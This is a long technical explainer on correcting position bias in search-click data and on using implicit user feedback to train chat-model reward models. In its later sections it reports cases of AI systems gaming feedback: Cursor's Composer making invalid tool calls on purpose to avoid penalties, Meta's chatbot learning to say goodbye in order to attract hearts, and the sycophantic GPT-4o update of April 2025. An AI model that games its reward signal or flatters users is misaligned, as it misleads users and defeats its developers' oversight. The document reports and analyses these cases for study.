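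Craswell, Taylor and colleagues altered the rankings of a major search engine to compare explanations of position bias (*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, 2008). The cascade model best explained the clicks at the top ranks, while simple position models did not fit the data well.

Neither basic model fits the students' clicks on the 79 pages where the top two results were equally relevant. If students examined both results equally, the position-based model predicts equal numbers of clicks. Students clicked the first result on 20 of the pages, or about a quarter. The cascade model predicts that they would click the second at the same rate on the other 59, which is about 15 pages, but they did so on only four. Trust could explain the shortfall, but so could pages where both results were bad, since students would tend to skip both.

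### One query, two explanations

The two models give very different results for a query that Chapelle and Zhang found in a log of 58 million search sessions from the UK. People who searched for "myspace", a social network, usually saw uk.myspace.com first and www.myspace.com second. With that order, they clicked www.myspace.com in 11% of sessions. But the search engine's rankings varied, partly because of tests, and when www.myspace.com appeared first, people clicked it in 97% of sessions.

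Across the log, a result typically got about twice as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 2, so a position-based model would double the 11% click rate at rank 2 and predict about 22% at rank 1. Chapelle and Zhang's logistic version, which adds the effects of rank and relevance before converting them to a probability, predicted 21%. To match both observed rates, a model of this kind would have to assume that users were about nine times as likely to examine rank 1 as rank 2, which would be wrong for most other queries.

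The cascade model explains both rates through the result above. If 97% of users would click on www.myspace.com when they saw it, a rate of 11% at rank 2 means only about 11% of users got that far. The rest had already clicked on the UK page. The address was equally relevant in both places, but in one it had a much stronger competitor above it.

The basic cascade model allows only one click per search and assumes that a user who clicks on nothing has read the entire list. Chapelle and Zhang's extension separates the chance that a result attracts a click from the chance that the page then satisfies the user. In their model, an unsatisfied user may continue down the list or give up, and predictions were most accurate when the chance of continuing was set to 0.9. Using the sessions where www.myspace.com was not ranked first, the extended model predicted that the site would have a click rate of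 95% at rank 1.

Both basic models assume that once a user examines a result, its position no longer affects whether they click. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) tested this assumption on pages like those of film-streaming services, with ten rows of fifteen films each. In eye-tracking data from 87 people and 2,375 screens, the chance of a click on an examined film still varied with its position. Some of the variation along a row could be due to the films themselves, because each row was sorted from most to least popular. People also mostly ignored the row headings, although an earlier click model for such pages assumed that they read a heading before looking at the films below it.

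## Correcting clicks for rank

In the position-based model, the probability of a click is θ × γ, where θ is the probability that the user examines the rank and γ is the probability that the result is relevant. A developer who knows θ for each rank can divide the click rate by θ to recover γ. Inverse propensity weighting applies the same correction to individual clicks, weighting each one by 1/θ, where θ is the click's propensity. If users examine a rank a quarter of the time, each click there counts as four.

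Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Result A, at rank 1, is relevant to 30% of them, and everyone examines it. Result B, at rank 4, is relevant to 60%, but only 25% of users examine it.

| | A, at rank 1 | B, at rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would find it relevant | 300 | 600 |
| Clicks | 300 | 150 |
| Weighted clicks, with B's propensity at its true value of 0.25 | 300 | 600 |
| Weighted clicks, with B's propensity wrongly set at 0.50 | 300 | 300 |
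| Weighted clicks, with B's propensity wrongly set at 0.10 | 300 | 1,500 |

With the right propensity, the weighted clicks match the number of users who would find each result relevant. The two results tie if the propensity is set to 0.50, and if it is set to 0.10, result B seems relevant to more people than made the search.

Let C be 1 if a user clicks and 0 otherwise. Then C/θ equals 1/θ with probability θ × γ, and 0 the rest of the time, so its average is (1/θ) × θ × γ = γ. This makes C/θ an unbiased estimate of γ, meaning that its errors average out over many searches. The argument holds only if the click model and the propensities are right and no relevant result sits at a rank with a propensity of zero.

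Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this correction into a method for training rankers. They score a ranking by adding up the ranks of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. Each logged click contributes the clicked result's rank in the new ranking, divided by the click's propensity. In the example, putting A first and B second gives a total of 300 × 1 + 600 × 2 = 1,500, while the opposite order gives 1,200, so B should be first. With unweighted clicks, the totals are 600 and 750, so A would stay first.

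Unclicked results add nothing to this sum, so the developer doesn't need to know whether users examined them. Queries don't have to repeat either, because the propensities depend on rank and are the same for every query. Click models that estimate the relevance of each result usually require many repetitions of the same query, which are rare when people search their own email.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. In the example, the standard deviation is about 14 for A's total and 45 for B's, since each click at rank 4 counts as four. If users examined B's rank only 1% of the time, 1,000 searches would produce about six clicks, each counting as 100, and the standard deviation would be about 244. Developers therefore usually set a minimum propensity, a practice called clipping. With a minimum of 0.1, those six clicks would give a steadier total of about 60, but the true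 figure is 600. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, finds it surprising that researchers emphasize proofs of unbiasedness so much and then run their experiments with clipping, which makes the estimates biased.

### Finding the propensities

Only the ratios between propensities matter, because doubling all of them halves every weight and leaves the order of results unchanged. The most direct way to find the ratios is to shuffle the results randomly. Every rank then holds equally good results on average, so differences in click rates between ranks come only from how often users examine each rank. But users get worse pages while the experiment runs.

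Joachims and colleagues proposed a milder experiment that swaps the top result with one from a randomly chosen rank. If users click the normally top result in 40% of searches when it stays at rank 1 and in 10% when it moves to rank 4, they examine rank 4 a quarter as often as rank 1.

A search engine may already have the data needed to measure how rank affects clicks. Developers often test rankers by giving different users different versions, so the same result appears at different ranks for the same query. Intervention harvesting compares the result's click rates at those ranks, without a new experiment. It works only if the changes in rank are unrelated to changes in relevance. If a ranker moves a news story up on the day people want to read it, the extra clicks will look like an effect of rank.

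The method also assumes that examination depends only on rank. Harvesting from the "myspace" query alone would give rank 2 a propensity of about 0.11, which is far too low for most other queries.

Joint estimation fits examination and relevance together, usually by predicting relevance from features such as how well the document's words match the query. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, describe and test two such methods. Regression EM (short for expectation-maximisation) starts from a guess at both probabilities and repeats two steps:

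1. For each unclicked result, calculate how likely it is that the user examined it and how likely it is that the result was relevant. A clicked result counts as both examined and relevant.
2. Refit the examination rates and the relevance model to these probabilities.

Suppose the current estimates for a result at rank 4 are a probability of θ = 0.25 that a user looks at it and γ = 0.60 that it is relevant. If a user doesn't click on it, the probability that it was relevant to that user falls only to 53%, because the user probably never saw it. At rank 1, where everyone looks, a missing click would reduce that probability to zero.

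The dual learning algorithm uses inverse weighting to train two models together. It trains a ranking model on clicks divided by the estimated probability that the user examined the result, and an examination model on clicks divided by the estimated probability that the result is relevant. Each model uses the other's latest estimates.

### What the log must contain

Suppose result B only ever appears at rank 4 and gets clicks in 15% of searches. An examination rate of 25% and a relevance of 60% would explain the clicks, but so would 50% and 30%. More searches won't show which pair is correct, because both predict the same clicks. The parameters are therefore not identifiable, meaning that more than one set of values fits even with unlimited data.

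Oosterhuis gives an example with four results that appear in two different orders. The table shows how often users click on each.

| Rank | One order | The other order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 90% | B, 80% |
| 2 | B, 64% | A, 72% |
| 3 | C, 40% | D, 20% |
| 4 | D, 5% | C, 10% |

If users always examine rank 1, then A is relevant to 90% of them, B is relevant to 80%, and users examine rank 2 in 80% of searches. C must be relevant to twice as many users as D. But C could be relevant to 50% of users, with rank 3 examined 80% of the time, or to everyone, with rank 3 examined 40% of the time. We can't tell from the log whether C belongs above both A and B or below them.

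The gap arises because no result moved between the top two ranks and the bottom two. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) builds on a proof by Chen and colleagues that states the condition as a graph, in which two ranks are linked if the same result has appeared at both for the same query. If the model gives each result its own relevance value, the links must connect all the ranks, directly or through other ranks. In Oosterhuis's example, one result that appeared at both rank 2 and rank 3 would be enough. The swap experiment meets the condition by design because it links every rank it tests to rank 1.

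A model that predicts relevance from features can work without such moves, but it needs similar documents to appear at different ranks, and its predictions must change smoothly as the features change. A longer list of features describes documents better but makes it less likely that any two are similar.

### When users trust the ranking

Inverse weighting corrects for results that users overlook. It can also preserve the order of results despite mistaken clicks, provided the mistakes are equally common at every rank. If users click on 90% of the relevant results they examine and 10% of the irrelevant ones, the weighted totals for A and B become 340 and 580 instead of 300 and 600. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same, just as random label flips weaken a preference without reversing it.

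Trust bias makes mistaken clicks more common at the top. Suppose that users click on every relevant result they examine, and also on half of the irrelevant results at rank 1 and a tenth of those at rank 4. A gets 300 clicks from users who find it relevant and 350 from the other 700, or 650 in all. Of the 250 users who examine B, 150 find it relevant and click, and 10 of the other 100 also click. Weighting B's 160 clicks by four gives 640, so A comes out ahead even though only 30% of users find it relevant, compared with 60% for B.

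Different weights wouldn't solve the problem. In this example, a result relevant to nobody gets 500 clicks at rank 1 and 25 at rank 4, so its clicks at rank 4 would have to count 20 times as much to make the totals equal. A result relevant to everybody gets 1,000 and 250, so its clicks at rank 4 would have to count only 4 times as much. The right weight depends on relevance, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke prove in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) that no set of weights works except in special cases that are very unlikely in practice. Their proof also covers an earlier correction that Agarwal and colleagues designed for trust bias.

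The solution is to subtract the expected mistaken clicks before weighting. Let a and b again be the chances that a user who examines a relevant or an irrelevant result clicks on it. The probability of a click is then

P(click) = α × γ + β, where α = θ × (a − b) and β = θ × b.

Solving for relevance gives the estimate (C − β)/α for each time a result appears. For A, β and α are both 0.5, so its total is (650 − 500)/0.5 = 300. For B, β is 0.025 and α is 0.225, so its total is (160 − 25)/0.225 = 600. Vardasbi and colleagues call this an affine correction, after the mathematical term for multiplying by one number and adding another. Appearances without a click now affect the total too. At rank 1, each one subtracts 1 from A's total, and each click adds 1.

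In simulations with up to 8 million clicks, the affine correction produced better rankers than plain weighting once there were more than a million. With fewer, it did about as well or slightly worse. The simulated clicks came from the same model that the correction assumes, so its advantage could be smaller with real users.

Oosterhuis later proved that any such method, which adjusts clicks one at a time and averages them, can be unbiased only if plotting click probability against relevance gives a straight line. The cascade model meets this condition, because the chance of a click is the result's relevance multiplied by the chance that the user clicked on nothing above it. But the line is far from straight if users read the whole list and choose one result with a probability proportional to its relevance. If the relevance of all the other results adds up to 0.01, a result with a relevance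 of 0.1 gets 91% of the clicks, and one with a relevance of 1 gets 99%.

With only two items, this way of choosing is the Bradley-Terry model. Averaging adjusted wins therefore can't recover the strengths behind preference labels. Developers instead have to fit a model of the choice, as they do when training a reward model.

### Simulated clicks and a live search engine

Joachims and colleagues first tested inverse weighting on simulated clicks. They used a public Yahoo collection of graded documents, treated the two highest grades as relevant, and simulated users who examined rank 10 a tenth as often as rank 1. These users clicked on a tenth of the irrelevant results they examined, so about a third of all clicks were mistakes.

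As the number of clicks grew, the ranker trained on weighted clicks approached the quality of one trained on all the true grades. The ranker trained on unweighted clicks barely improved, because extra clicks repeated the same bias. It outperformed the weighted ranker only when clicks were scarce and the weighted totals were unstable, and clipping helped the weighted ranker in that case. The weighted ranker still did better when 60% of clicks fell on irrelevant documents.

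Propensities that underestimated how often users examined low ranks could do real damage, because they give a few clicks enormous weight. Overestimates were less harmful and still gave better results than no weighting, which amounts to assuming that users examine everything.

The researchers then tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. They ran the swap experiment for seven days to estimate propensities and trained on about 7,200 clicks from 21 days of ordinary use. To compare two rankers, they merged their rankings into one list and counted which ranker's results users clicked more.

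| Weighted training against | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's hand-tuned ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The same method without weights | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences are statistically significant. Excluding ties, weighted training won 64% and 61% of the comparisons. The experiment covered fewer than 500 searches on one specialised site and measured success by clicks.

Most developers have no true relevance grades for choosing settings such as the minimum propensity. Joachims and colleagues chose their settings using weighted clicks from days they had held back from training. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) criticises many studies for choosing settings with unbiased judgments that are rarely available in practice, or with clicks that still contain position bias. It proposes removing the estimated effect of rank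 from the clicks used to choose settings, as well as from the training clicks.

### The test on Baidu's logs

The Chinese search company Baidu released a much larger dataset in 2022, with logs of 1.2 billion search sessions and expert grades for 397,572 query-document pairs. Its creators tested four standard corrections and found that, overall, none produced significantly better rankers than training on raw clicks.

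Hager and colleagues found several weaknesses in that test. It used fixed propensities from a software library instead of estimates from Baidu's own data, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders. A random ordering of the graded documents scored higher than any of the trained rankers.

They ran the comparison again with cleaned data, new propensity estimates and carefully tuned settings. They trained most of their rankers on about 1.8 million sessions, a small part of the full log, and the test used expert grades for 6,985 queries. Regression EM and three versions of intervention harvesting all gave similar estimates of a strong position bias.

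Correcting for rank improved predictions of clicks. With features from a language model the researchers had trained on Baidu's data, the prediction error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) fell from 0.221 without correction to between 0.213 and 0.215. But the rankings hardly improved by the experts' standards. The table gives discounted cumulative gain (DCG) over the top ten results for rankers with the same features. DCG is nDCG without the final division, so it isn't capped at 1. Higher is still better.

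| Loss | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise: predicts each click separately | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 (regression EM) |
| Listwise: compares all results on a page | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 (dual learning) |
| LambdaRank: compares pairs, with more weight on those that matter most to the ranking score | 8.23 | – | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |

The largest gain from any correction was 0.11. Switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank gained 0.69 without any correction. Replacing the features from Baidu's original language model with features from the researchers' own model raised the uncorrected pointwise score by 1.44. A few of the gains from correction were statistically significant, but they didn't hold across losses and features.

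Corrections had larger effects when the researchers used them to train entire language models, but they did not always improve the results. The pointwise result was 7.25 without correction, 6.30 with inverse weighting, and 7.46 with a two-tower model, which adds a score for rank to a score for relevance and converts the sum to a click probability. The best of the six models scored 8.48 with a listwise loss and no correction.

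BM25, which matches words and doesn't learn from clicks, scored 9.54 and beat every click-trained model in the study, including some that used BM25's score as an input. A developer can thus measure the effect of rank on clicks quite well without knowing how much correcting for it will improve the ranking. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) likewise notes that developers lack guidance on what a measured amount of bias means for ranking quality.

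### Why better click predictions didn't help

The four similar estimates make it unlikely that Baidu's users had no position bias. Hager and colleagues also take the agreement as a sign that the bias could be identified from the log, but it is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Three of the estimates depend on the same results moving between ranks, and the researchers suspect that Baidu's system moved them for reasons connected with the search.

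Users may also behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows, but in earlier simulations correcting for position alone still helped somewhat when they did. Later work has tried richer models. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) estimates propensities for queries as well as for individual results and tests this on 485,342 of the Baidu sessions. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) allows examination to differ between users, who may be on phones or computers.

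Another possibility is that Baidu's existing ranker was too good. If the best results are nearly always at the top, the effects of rank and relevance on clicks are hard to separate. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke studied this with two-tower models and simulated clicks. They found that a strong ranker did no harm by itself. The model recovered the true effect of rank as long as it matched users' behaviour and its parameters were identifiable.

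When the model was wrong, the errors grew as the ranking became more fixed. In one simulation, the search engine used 136 features to rank documents but the model had only 100 of them, so the model's estimate of the effect of rank included part of the effect of the missing features. Giving less weight to documents at their usual ranks removed the error added by the more fixed ranking, as long as the ranking sometimes varied, but it did not remove the error from the missing features.

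The graded queries and documents also differed from those in the log. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data, and the experts also graded documents sampled from the top 1,000, while users clicked on top-ten results. The difference in documents might explain BM25's success. Nearly every top-ten result contains the words of the query, so training on clicks gives a model little evidence that matching words matter, and it could then score documents from further down very inaccurately.

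Finally, clicks and expert grades may measure different things. A user clicks in the middle of some task, after reading a title and a short extract, while an expert follows written guidelines and may not know what the user needed. Even if a correction for rank perfectly recovered what users want to click on, the experts could still disagree.

Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, found some support for both of the last two explanations. They trained rankers on clicks from two Chinese search engines, Sogou and Baidu, and on a language model's relevance labels for the same kind of results. They tested the rankers against human grades. On the Sogou data, correcting for rank alone again made almost no difference. The nDCG over the top ten results was 0.867 with raw clicks and 0.866 with dual learning, compared with 0.882 with the language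 model's labels.

In this comparison, the best click-trained ranker was slightly ahead over the top ten results on frequent queries and behind on rarer ones, for both search engines. On frequent Sogou queries it was much better at choosing the first result, with an nDCG of 0.92 compared with 0.83. Yu and colleagues suggest that popular queries have many results on the right subject, and that clicks show which of them users consider authoritative or well made. The language model mostly judged whether the text matched the query.

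When the researchers added to the test ten documents that they had checked and found irrelevant, the click-trained ranker's score fell further than the other ranker's. Adding irrelevant documents to its training data improved the click-trained ranker. Ten documents are a small sample, but the finding fits the idea that training data drawn from top-ten clicks contains few bad results.

The language model's advantage on the Sogou data may come partly from the search engine's ranking, because the model labelled each page of results as a list in the engine's order. When the model labelled each document alone, a ranker trained on those labels scored 0.864, slightly below the one trained on raw clicks. Training on clicks and list-based labels together gave 0.890, better than either alone, so each probably contained some information that the other lacked.

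## Copies, ratings and other user signals in chat products

Chat products keep logs much like those of search engines. These logs can record when a user copies or shares an answer, clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, asks the model to try again, or rephrases the request. These signals are implicit feedback, which people leave without being asked for a judgment.

The correction for rank carries over to such logs quite directly, with one change. Search users never look at many of the results on a page, but a chat product usually shows a single response, and the user has nearly always seen it. What is usually missing is the next step, because many people read a good answer and then do nothing. Willingness to act therefore takes the place of examination:

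P(copy) = P(satisfied) × P(willing to act)

Suppose that coding answers satisfy 60% of users and half of those users copy them, for a copy rate of 30%. Conversational answers satisfy 80% of users, but only 5% of those users copy them, for a copy rate of 4%. By copy rate, the coding answers look more than seven times better. Dividing each copy rate by the propensity, which is the probability that a satisfied user copies the answer, recovers the satisfaction rates of 60% and 80%. Inverse propensity weighting makes the same correction for clicks.

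Where users look can still help indicate their preferences when responses are long. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read responses to 1,336 multi-turn questions. Adding these records raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

### Who leaves a rating

Users rarely give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks and reports ratings for only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In Meta's chatbot, users can react to a message with a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

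Unlike copies, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings include a clear negative signal, but satisfied and dissatisfied users may not be equally likely to click. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates products in which dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to respond. At the paper's overall satisfaction rate of 62.5%, if 2% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, only 14% of the ratings are positive. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations corrects for topics that attract many ratings, but not for the imbalance within each topic.

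The imbalance could also be in the opposite direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the ratings users gave Anthropic's Claude in October 2024 were positive, but warns that these users are self-selected. About 86% of users were satisfied if dissatisfied users were twice as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, and about 61% if satisfied users were twice as likely to leave one.

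### Four hidden groups

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, which jointly estimates users' satisfaction and willingness to act. It assumes that users copy an answer exactly when they are both satisfied and willing to act. Answers fall into four groups, depending on which of these conditions are met. The table uses the rates from the example to show how likely an uncopied answer is to belong to each group.

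| Group | Uncopied coding answer | Uncopied conversational answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and willing | 0% | 0% |
| Satisfied but unwilling | 43% | 79% |
| Dissatisfied but willing | 29% | 1% |
| Dissatisfied and unwilling | 29% | 20% |

For coding answers, the user is satisfied but unwilling to copy in 60% × 50% = 30% of all cases. Since 70% of answers go uncopied, these cases make up 30/70, or 43%, of the uncopied answers. A "dissatisfied but willing" user is one who would have copied a better answer.

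ImplicitRM uses two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates satisfaction and the other willingness, both from the text of the prompt and response. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current estimates to calculate the four probabilities for every uncopied answer. A copied answer belongs to the satisfied and willing group with certainty.
2. Adjust the satisfaction network towards the total probability of the two satisfied groups, and the willingness network towards the total probability of the two willing groups.

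A coding answer that the user doesn't copy therefore counts as 43% satisfied, whereas a naive method would count it as a failure. After training, the satisfaction network is used as the reward model.

The researchers prove that the loss for the satisfaction network is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate if everyone's satisfaction were known. In the coding example, the 30% of answers that users copied count fully and the other 70% count as 0.43 each, which makes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.60, the true rate. The proof requires the four group probabilities to be correct. Calculating the 43% took the satisfaction rate and the willingness, neither of which the developer knows.

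### Two explanations for one copy rate

A copy rate alone can't separate satisfaction from willingness to copy, just as clicks at a single rank can't separate relevance from examination. A 30% copy rate fits 60% satisfaction and 50% willingness as well as it fits 50% satisfaction and 60% willingness. Training would leave either pair of estimates unchanged. With the second pair, for example, an uncopied answer has a 29% chance of having satisfied the user, so the updated satisfaction estimate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.29 = 0.50, the same as before. If both estimates started at 50%, they would settle at about 55% each, which also multiplies out to 30%.

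Regression EM, which alternates between the same two steps for clicks, is partly protected from this problem because it assumes that examination depends only on rank. ImplicitRM predicts both factors from the same text, and its equations treat them symmetrically. Swapping the two networks would not change the predicted copy rate for any answer, so the loss does not identify which network has learned satisfaction.

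Separating the factors therefore requires an assumption or data from outside the log. A developer could assume that willingness depends only on the kind of request, though this would still leave the level of willingness uncertain. Alternatively, the developer could collect direct ratings or run an experiment.

### Results with simulated copies

Wang and colleagues simulated all the copies in their experiments, using three public datasets: HelpSteer (helpfulness ratings), UltraFeedback (overall scores from GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (ratings for the severity of any harm). They split each set of ratings at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, then hid some of the satisfied labels. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

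| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: no copy means dissatisfied | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse weighting helped little here because the researchers' version still treated uncopied answers as failures. ImplicitRM's lead over the best alternatives was small, and on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback one of them had a lower average absolute error. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method was largest when signals were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when a tenth of the satisfied cases produced a copy, and 0.10 when nine tenths did.

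However, the simulation leaves out the problem in the coding example. The chance that a user acted depended on whether the label was satisfied or dissatisfied, not on the kind of request, and the researchers then hid or revealed copies at random to reach a chosen rate. A satisfied user was therefore as likely to copy a conversational answer as a coding one. When the researchers froze the willingness network, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22, which they take as evidence that willingness varies between responses. But willingness didn't vary among satisfied cases in this data, so R² more likely fell because the network was frozen at a poor value.

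Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models for safety. One seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.84 for the naive method and 0.91 for the best alternative they tried. But the simulated users in this test "copied" only answers that annotators had rated less harmful, and real users don't reliably reward safe answers.

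### Praise and complaints in real conversations

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. They used two public collections of conversations: WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS, from a site where people compare models. In a hand-labelled sample, 109 of the 111 user messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The negative feedback included corrections, requests for missing information and rephrased requests. The share may be so high partly because people who got what they wanted had already left the conversation.

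Users sometimes praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections, and in LMSYS many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety training. A reward model trained on this praise would favour compliance with harmful requests.

Finding feedback automatically is also difficult. With the researchers' improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

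Training on these signals gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B towards responses that users praised in LMSYS and away from those they criticised. Its score stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, hand-written questions, and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised responses using the complaints, and trained Vicuna on the rewrites. The resulting model scored higher on MT-Bench than one trained on new answers written without the complaints (6.68 compared with 6.53), but lower on WildBench (24.5 compared with 28.7).

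Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such tests undervalue feedback because language models do the judging. They had a larger and a smaller model revise criticised answers with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% with it and 26% without. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a model judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, with ties counted as failures.

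A language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on real complaints its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa 0.24). The evidence is firmer for errors the researchers planted, where kappa was 0.81. On those errors, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one, so judges seem to miss some real improvements.

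Many complaints reflect only what one person wants. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select the complaints that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and 48% of all the complaints qualified.

### When a model learns to attract reactions

Han and colleagues tested users' heart reactions as a training signal for Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, treating responses without one as negatives. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. They then trained new versions to raise this score alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

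| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The new versions learned to close conversations, asking about half as many follow-up questions, and one response to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting. The responses also became more cheerful, which users may have liked, so the extra hearts didn't all come from goodbyes.

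A goodbye can make satisfied users more likely to leave a heart, even if the answer is no better. If it doubles that likelihood, a heart that follows a goodbye should count half as much as other hearts, but the naive reward model doesn't adjust for this.

The reward model for hearts also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score.

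A model can also learn to avoid negative feedback. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on signals from live use. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose, probably because discarded examples couldn't lower its score. Cursor argues that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed in live use, because users are trying to get work done. That depends on whether the reward captures what users want. In Meta's test, the rate of hearts rose along with the goodbyes.

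### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

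In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no test with the thumbs signal removed, so the account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from ratings.

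The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. Such trials are partly based on thumbs ratings, so this one could easily have had the same bias as the new reward signal. OpenAI later said the decision was wrong and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

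Correcting for willingness to rate would not have solved this problem, because the correction estimates how many users liked an answer, and users can like bad advice. If 70% of users like a flattering answer and only some of them click thumbs-up, a perfect correction recovers the 70%.

### Experiments that could measure willingness

In search, swapping results between ranks reveals how often users examine each rank. The nearest equivalent in a chat product would be to vary the copy button's prominence for randomly chosen users. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, studied how interface design affects implicit feedback. If a less visible button cut the copy rate for coding answers from 30% to 15%, the developer would know that users' willingness to copy a satisfactory answer had halved. But that willingness could have fallen from 50%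 to 25% or from 60% to 30%, so the satisfaction rate would remain unknown. The test also couldn't show how willingness differs between coding and conversation, because changing the button doesn't change the type of request.

Another experiment would randomly assign users with similar requests to one of two models. If users copied 30% of one model's coding answers and 24% of the other's, and were equally willing to copy from both, the first model satisfied 1.25 times as many people, however willing they were. This relative measure is often enough for training a reward model, which mainly has to compare responses to the same prompt. The comparison fails if one model's answers are easier to copy, perhaps because it puts code in a separate block, or if they invite reactions, as the goodbyes did.

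The most informative test would ask a random sample of users whether the answer had helped. If 60% of the coding users said yes, dividing the 30% copy rate by 60% would give a willingness of 50%. Some users wouldn't reply, and they might differ from those who did. The developer could check for this by sending reminders to a random subset of users. If the reminders brought in many more replies without changing the share of positive ones, nonresponse would be less of a concern.

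Asking for a rating can also change it. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that automatic requests often annoy people, who may then give bad ratings because of the interruption. A permanent feedback button doesn't interrupt anyone, but it usually gets fewer responses, and these may come mostly from people with very positive or very negative views. A user may also approve of flattering advice at first and regret it a week later. Developers could randomly vary the delay before asking to see whether approval lasts.

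## Order effects when two responses are compared

Labels from paid annotators can contain an order effect, in which the response in one slot wins more often than its content warrants. Paid annotators label every pair they receive, so a developer doesn't have to estimate their willingness to react. If they also read both responses, each response's probability of being examined (its propensity) is 1. Dividing by the propensity, which corrects for unexamined results in click logs, then leaves the labels and any order effect unchanged.

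When an annotator compares two responses, their order can favour either one, even though the annotator has seen both. The second may be fresher in memory, or the first may set the standard for the second. Position bias in a list of search results, by contrast, mostly hurts results that users never see.

### A long second response

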